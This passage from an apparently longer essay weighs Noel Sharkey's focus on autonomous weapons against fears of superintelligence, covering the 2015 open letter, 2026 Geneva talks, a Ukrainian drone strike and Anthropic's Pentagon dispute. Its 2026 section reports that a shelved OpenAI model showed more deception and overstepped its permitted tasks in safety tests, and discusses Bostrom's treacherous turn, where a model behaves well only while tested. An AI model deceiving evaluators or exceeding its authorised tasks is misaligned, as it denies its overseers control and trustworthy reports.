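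The blogger at Afflictor took the opposite view, arguing that rules written now for superintelligence would soon be out of date and that future people could think the matter through for themselves. This is persuasive about detailed rules, but less so about basic questions, such as how to specify a goal without leaving out something important. It also assumes that people will have enough time between seeing the danger clearly and having to deal with it. Hawking expected machines to improve themselves so fast that there might not be much time.

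None of this settles how much work to do on the danger from superintelligence. Muehlhauser described the resources going into the problem as small, though growing, and a danger that experts put at several per cent surely deserved more than a handful of researchers. Governments in 2014 could negotiate a weapons treaty and think about superintelligence at the same time. If one had been forced to choose, it should probably have chosen the treaty, which was more urgent.

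### Bishop and artificial stupidity

Sharkey did not reply to Hawking. The closest substitute came from Mark Bishop, an AI researcher at Goldsmiths in London and a member of Sharkey's committee. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, Bishop disagreed with Hawking because he thought computers would never match every human mental ability, but he agreed that AI might threaten humanity's future, since even limited machines might do so as autonomous weapons.

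Bishop had three arguments for the first half. The first came from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined following a program's instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. Searle argued that he could produce sensible answers in Chinese without understanding a word, so running a program isn't enough for understanding. The second was Bishop's own, which he called Dancing with Pixies. If running a program produced consciousness, he argued, almost everything would be conscious, because over a short period you can match the states of a rock to the steps of the program. Since few people believe that rocks are conscious, he concluded that programs aren't either. The third came from the physicist Roger Penrose, who used Gödel's theorem to argue that mathematicians have an insight no computer can have. The theorem is that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some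 truths unproved.

The first two arguments don't weaken Bostrom's case, and neither do Sharkey's doubts about computation. The argument from Penrose is the only one about what machines can do, and it has become less convincing because AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Even if these systems lack some special insight, they evidently don't need it to prove such theorems.

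Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, added that a person working with an AI would always be more powerful than the AI alone. He also asked why a robot that can't form its own goals would set out to subjugate mankind, unless an engineer had programmed it to. Bostrom would reply that this could happen if an engineer carelessly programmed the robot to do something else.

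Bishop's best example supports Bostrom's point. In April 2011, two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a scholarly book about flies up to $23,698,655.93. One program always charged slightly less than its rival, and the other always charged a good deal more than the first, so every round pushed both prices up. Neither seller wanted that price, but each program did what its owner had told it to do. But a seller could correct the price in a minute, whereas Bostrom was worried about a machine that people couldn't correct.

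Bishop used the story to warn about weapons. He described the armed robots that South Korea had put on its border with the North, which people operated from a nearby command centre, and imagined North Korea responding with similar robots that had no human operators. A small incursion could then escalate as quickly as the price of the book had, and North Korea has nuclear weapons. It is doubtful that a nuclear war in Korea could end humanity, so "existential" may be too strong. But Sharkey also feared what could happen when rival machines interact, and if Bishop might be right, Sharkey can't conclude that AI poses no existential threat from the fact that machines are stupid.

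### The letter of July 2015

The two causes came together in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute (2015), an American non-profit that works on existential risks, released an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Hawking and Musk signed it, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 21 of its staff, according to *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2015). By the following January, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed.

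The signatories' reasons differed somewhat from Sharkey's. He had mostly argued that machines were too stupid to choose targets lawfully, while they feared that the weapons would work. They thought deployment was feasible within years, legally or not, and that if one major power pushed ahead, the others would follow. Since the weapons might need no rare materials, they would become cheap enough to reach terrorists and warlords, who could use them for assassinations or to kill members of one ethnic group.

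Sharkey also signed the letter, but his opinion of it is less clear. In *Ban autonomous weapons, urge AI experts including Hawking, Musk and Wozniak*, a report for the technology site CNET, Westaway (2015) quoted him as saying that killer robots "will look like tanks" or ships or jet fighters, and that the aim was to keep the decision to kill away from machines. But he had said this a few weeks earlier, so it isn't a comment on the letter. His committee, ICRAC, welcomed the letter in *LAWS* (2015).

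The letter is some evidence against the distraction claim, because Musk and Hawking, both known for warning about superintelligence, brought Sharkey's cause enormous publicity. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) lists 1,821 articles, 594 of them in English, compiled by an intern at Human Rights Watch. Much of the attention went to Musk, Hawking and the other famous signatories. The total is a little inflated, since the list includes stories about a question-and-answer session that Hawking was holding on Reddit.

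The headlines also show what he disliked. LiveScience's was "Ban Killer Robots Before They Take Over", and BuzzFeed wrote that Musk and Hawking wanted to save everyone from "the Terminators". Lucy Suchman, a signatory who had written with Sharkey before, tried to correct the picture that September in *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, published by Scientists for Global Responsibility. She explained that the signatories were worried about the gradual automation of existing weapons, not sentient robots. Sharkey had told *New Scientist* in 2009 that reporters lost interest when he said machines wouldn't take over the world. In 2015 they were interested in autonomous weapons, partly because they had confused the subject with superintelligence.

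### The Foundation for Responsible Robotics

On 11 December 2015 Sharkey and Aimee van Wynsberghe, an ethicist at the University of Twente, launched the Foundation for Responsible Robotics in London. IBTimes UK described it as a group of 22 scientists, engineers and legal scholars who would advise and lobby governments and companies. *Robot revolution raises urgent societal issues not yet addressed by policy* (Parkin, 2015), a release from Sheffield, quotes Sharkey's complaint that the social effects of automation were getting "only lip service".

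The harms he listed at the launch were all near-term. Warfare was the main one, according to The Independent's *How fearful should we be about the rise of the robots?*. BuzzFeed News' *Rise Of Robots Means UK Is "Sleepwalking" Into Danger* (2015) gives many of the others. Automation threatened millions of British jobs, and agricultural robots were already putting farm labourers out of work. Robots that looked after old people also filmed them. One American state allowed its police to arm drones with non-lethal weapons, and a South African firm had sold a mining company 25 drones with pepper spray and rubber bullets for use against striking miners. He also imagined terrorists loading 50 self-driving cars with explosives and programming in the target.

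Sharkey offered the drones as examples of autonomous weapons turned on civilians, but nothing in the account suggests that they chose their own targets. People used the drones against other people, as they would use the car bombs. The examples support the case for regulation, but not the claim that machines are too stupid to trust.

Sharkey compared robotics with the internet. Internet users in the 1980s would have laughed at anyone who predicted online shopping or child pornography, he said, and policymakers noticed too late. He wanted people to think about robots "before it sneaks up and bites us". Muehlhauser had given much the same reason for working on superintelligence early. Sharkey could answer that robots were already arriving, but his own example was of people failing to foresee what a technology would lead to.

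The Conversation noted that two non-profits had launched that weekend in response to public concern about AI and robots. One was OpenAI, which Musk co-chaired.

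## How the position has fared, 2016 to 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most capable systems.

Sharkey responded in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a page of comments for journalists. He made all three of his usual claims in fewer than a hundred words. AI poses many dangers, he wrote, but "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one". He put most of the risk down to "the Natural stupidity of believing the hype". He said researchers had found that AI systems used in policing, justice, job interviews and airport surveillance were inaccurate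 and biased against people of colour, women and people with disabilities. He argued that looking for risks that might never exist distracted from these problems.

The reply doesn't mention weapons, which is odd for the chair of a committee on robot arms control. Perhaps he was only being brief, but the omission makes his first claim look easier to defend than it is. Nobody thinks a biased passport gate could end humanity, but Mark Bishop, a member of Sharkey's committee, had argued that autonomous weapons might.

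Sharkey also treated a lack of evidence for a threat as if it showed that there was no threat, which doesn't follow, particularly when the threat comes from machines that nobody has built yet. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College, made the opposite mistake on the same page. He thought it prudent to treat superintelligent machines as a threat if nobody can prove that they couldn't find a way to eliminate people, but almost anything would count as a threat by that standard.

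Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at Bath, made the better complaint that the statement should have described at least one way AI could kill eight billion people, but didn't. Bostrom had given an argument in 2014, but it's fair to expect signatories to say whether they accept it.

Tony Cohn of Leeds, who had thought in 2014 that full AI was many decades off, still didn't think it imminent. But he said the time to start planning for much more powerful systems was "certainly now", because regulating them would take long international negotiations, as with nuclear war.

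### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Others on the page made different versions of Sharkey's claim about distraction. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute thought technology companies were using talk of superintelligence to divert attention from their own decisions, just as governments were drafting rules for AI. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that such talk drew attention away from the erosion of democracy, which some chief executives didn't want to face.

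In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then said how much various dangers worried them.

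Reading headlines about catastrophe made respondents more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias. If the distraction claim were right about the public, that concern should have fallen. Respondents were also much more worried about the immediate harms to begin with.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned the reading at random and had enough participants to detect a large drop in concern, so their study is good evidence about the effect of reading a few headlines. Living through years of coverage could have a different effect. More importantly, survey respondents can say they are very worried about both dangers, but funding agencies have limited money and parliaments have limited time for debate. Aitken's claim was about what regulators would do, and Sharkey's 2009 complaint was about what reporters would print. Testing those claims would require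 tracking grants, hearings and bills before and after the warnings.

There is a little evidence of that kind for weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks and released the 2015 open letter, has a head of military AI governance, Anna Hehir. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, she accused a minority of states of acting for "tech bosses and arms profiteers", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The institute evidently spends some of its money on Sharkey's cause, though one organisation doesn't prove much about the rest.

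Journalists still claimed that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from existing harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, included "AI war machines" among those harms. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) added, much as Sharkey had in 2007, that overstating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war.

The science writer Philip Ball went further, arguing in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Companies do have a motive to make their products sound powerful, which is a reason to look at what the products do rather than take the companies' word for it.

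### Capability and control in 2026

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published it eight days later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles, in every dimension, two other central problems of analysis. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle around. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

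Sharkey's usual explanation for an impressive machine, that people read too much into it, can't account for this one. By 19 October there was a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the system that found it. Sharkey also used to say that the intelligence belonged to whoever designed the algorithms. The designers deserve credit for the system, but they can't have put the proof into it, because nobody had one yet.

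The proof doesn't show that superintelligence has arrived or is about to. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check each attempt, which it can't do for a peace plan. Skill at mathematics also doesn't by itself make a machine dangerous.

OpenAI had meanwhile dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had difficulty keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

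Sharkey would probably dislike the word "deception", as he disliked the "guilt" variable in Arkin's robot. But a different word wouldn't help much, because a program that goes beyond what people authorised is a problem for them whether or not it does so intentionally.

The two episodes support the first half of Bostrom's argument. Machines are getting much better at some of the hardest intellectual work, and skilled engineers with strong reasons to get a model's behaviour right still sometimes get it wrong. They are much weaker evidence for the second half, in which a machine protects itself, gathers resources and becomes impossible to stop. OpenAI stopped at least the release of this model because the tests worked.

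On balance, the shelved model seems a mildly worrying sign of how well engineers can shape these systems, though it is also mildly reassuring about whether companies will act on bad results. Tests catch only models that misbehave during testing, and Bostrom's treacherous turn concerns models that behave well while being tested. Still, it would be strange to count a failed test and a passed test equally as evidence of coming catastrophe.

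Sharkey wrote "no evidence" more than three years before any of this. By the end of 2026 that was too strong, because there was evidence for parts of the argument. No one had yet shown that the parts add up to an existential threat, and it's hard to imagine a demonstration that wouldn't come too late to be useful.

### A drone at a petrol station

In the summer of 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Ukraine, and The New York Times reported that it had been fully autonomous. Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who helped Sharkey found ICRAC, discussed the case that September in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). By his account, somebody fired the drone in the general direction of a petrol station, and it then recognised the propane tanks and tried to crash into them.

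Sparrow wasn't convinced that this was full autonomy, because people had chosen the station and decided that the drone would attack gas tanks. He compared it to Ukrainian drones that chase a person or a tank after an operator has picked the target, which is useful when radio jamming cuts the operator off. The Harpy had been choosing its own radar targets for many years, and an American anti-ship missile picks out the most valuable ship in a group. It seemed new to him that the Russians were using such a drone, that it ran on a widely available Nvidia chip, and that civilians reportedly died.

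The drone counts as an autonomous weapon if selecting a target means choosing the particular tank, but not if it is enough for people to choose a type of object and a place. Under a loose enough definition, autonomous weapons are very old. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French analyst, observed in AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous too, since it explodes when someone steps on it.

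The case partly fits Sharkey's worry about discrimination, because nothing in Sparrow's description suggests that this drone could tell a station full of army lorries from one where families were filling their cars. But the drone seems to have done what its makers wanted, in which case it didn't mistake civilians for soldiers. The people who launched it sent it to a place where civilians were likely to be, and they could have done the same with an artillery shell.

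AFP reported that such weapons were not yet widely used that November, though analysts said that Russia had deployed them in Ukraine and that the United States had deployed them in its attacks on Iran.

AI that helps people choose targets had spread much further. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the Americans had engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in the war against Iran in 2026. De Roucy-Rochegonde asked what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement "rather than simply providing a rubber stamp". Sharkey makes the same objection to level 3 on his scale of human control, where a program selects a target and a person approves it.

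A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, too fast for a single officer to think about each. A hundred officers working eight-hour shifts would each have had ten targets, with about 48 minutes per target, which might be enough for real deliberation. So the number alone doesn't show that human approval had become a formality. Judging that would require knowing how many people were deciding, what they looked at and how often they said no.

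### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, followed by a formal group of government experts that has met every year since. Decisions require consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block one.

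In 2023 the members told the group to work out the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a conference document from UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. The phrase meant the members had not agreed whether the instrument would be binding. According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and the question went to a review conference in November.

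Most members wanted a treaty. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The UN secretary-general, the Pope and the Red Cross had also called for binding rules. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that the United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers, were opposed.

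The clearest account of the bargaining comes from Magnus Løvold of the Lex International Fund, who wanted a treaty and was angry that the talks didn't produce one. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that at the start of the week a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening the important words were all in square brackets, which diplomats use for text they haven't agreed. On Friday afternoon the protocol became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define. Overnight it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

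At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. An hour and a half later, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

In 2023 the members agreed to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 they agreed to elaborate the instrument itself over two years, still by consensus and still without settling whether it would be binding. That is some progress, though not much for three years. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, was more hopeful, saying in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the work ahead should establish which weapons the law already forbids and which it merely allows states to regulate. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law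 told Farge that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

Fear of superintelligence doesn't seem to have had much to do with this result. About a hundred governments paid enough attention to autonomous weapons to back a treaty, and a few powerful ones blocked it because they want to keep the option of using these weapons. It's difficult to see how less talk of extinction would have changed Russia's position, though it might have led American voters to press their government harder.

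Even a strong treaty might have missed much of what Sharkey objects to. Rickli called the Geneva agenda "very narrow" because it left out much of the AI used on the battlefield, especially the software that generates targets. National policies also let militaries decide how much human control is enough. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgement", and France bans fully autonomous weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control". Sharkey's conditions for meaningful human control are more specific, setting out what the operator must know and have time to do.

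Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider negotiating outside the convention, as happened with landmines and cluster bombs. That would remove the Russian and American vetoes, but the resulting treaty wouldn't bind countries that didn't join it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the extinction statement in 2023. The company asked the US government for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

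The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, which the court saw as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

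Sharkey could have given the same reason as Amodei, who said in a remark quoted by AFP that the best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Someone can consistently believe this and also fear extinction. An unreliable system sometimes does things nobody wanted. A weak one guiding a drone may kill the wrong people, and one far more capable than anyone who might correct it may cause the catastrophe Bostrom describes. GPT-6.1 Astra's trouble staying within its permissions would be a reason to keep such a model away from missiles, whichever outcome someone feared.

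Sharkey and Amodei may not always agree. Amodei was speaking about the systems of "today", and reliability can improve. Sharkey also wants a person to be accountable for each attack, and making the machine more reliable wouldn't meet that requirement.

The dispute hurt Anthropic considerably, which counts against the suspicion that companies talk about extinction to avoid facing present harms. But it involved only one company and one issue, and it has no bearing on biased hiring software.

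Elsewhere, superintelligence and autonomous weapons were still competing concerns. Jacobin published its interview with Sparrow after weeks of public argument about an AI apocalypse, and introduced it by reminding readers that AI was already killing people. Sparrow's comments on the drone were more cautious than the headline. He found it hard to get too worried about a modern anti-tank mine, even though it in a sense chooses its targets, since it can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle. He thought it was easier to see that something was wrong at the other extreme, with the Terminator or something like Claude choosing whom to attack.
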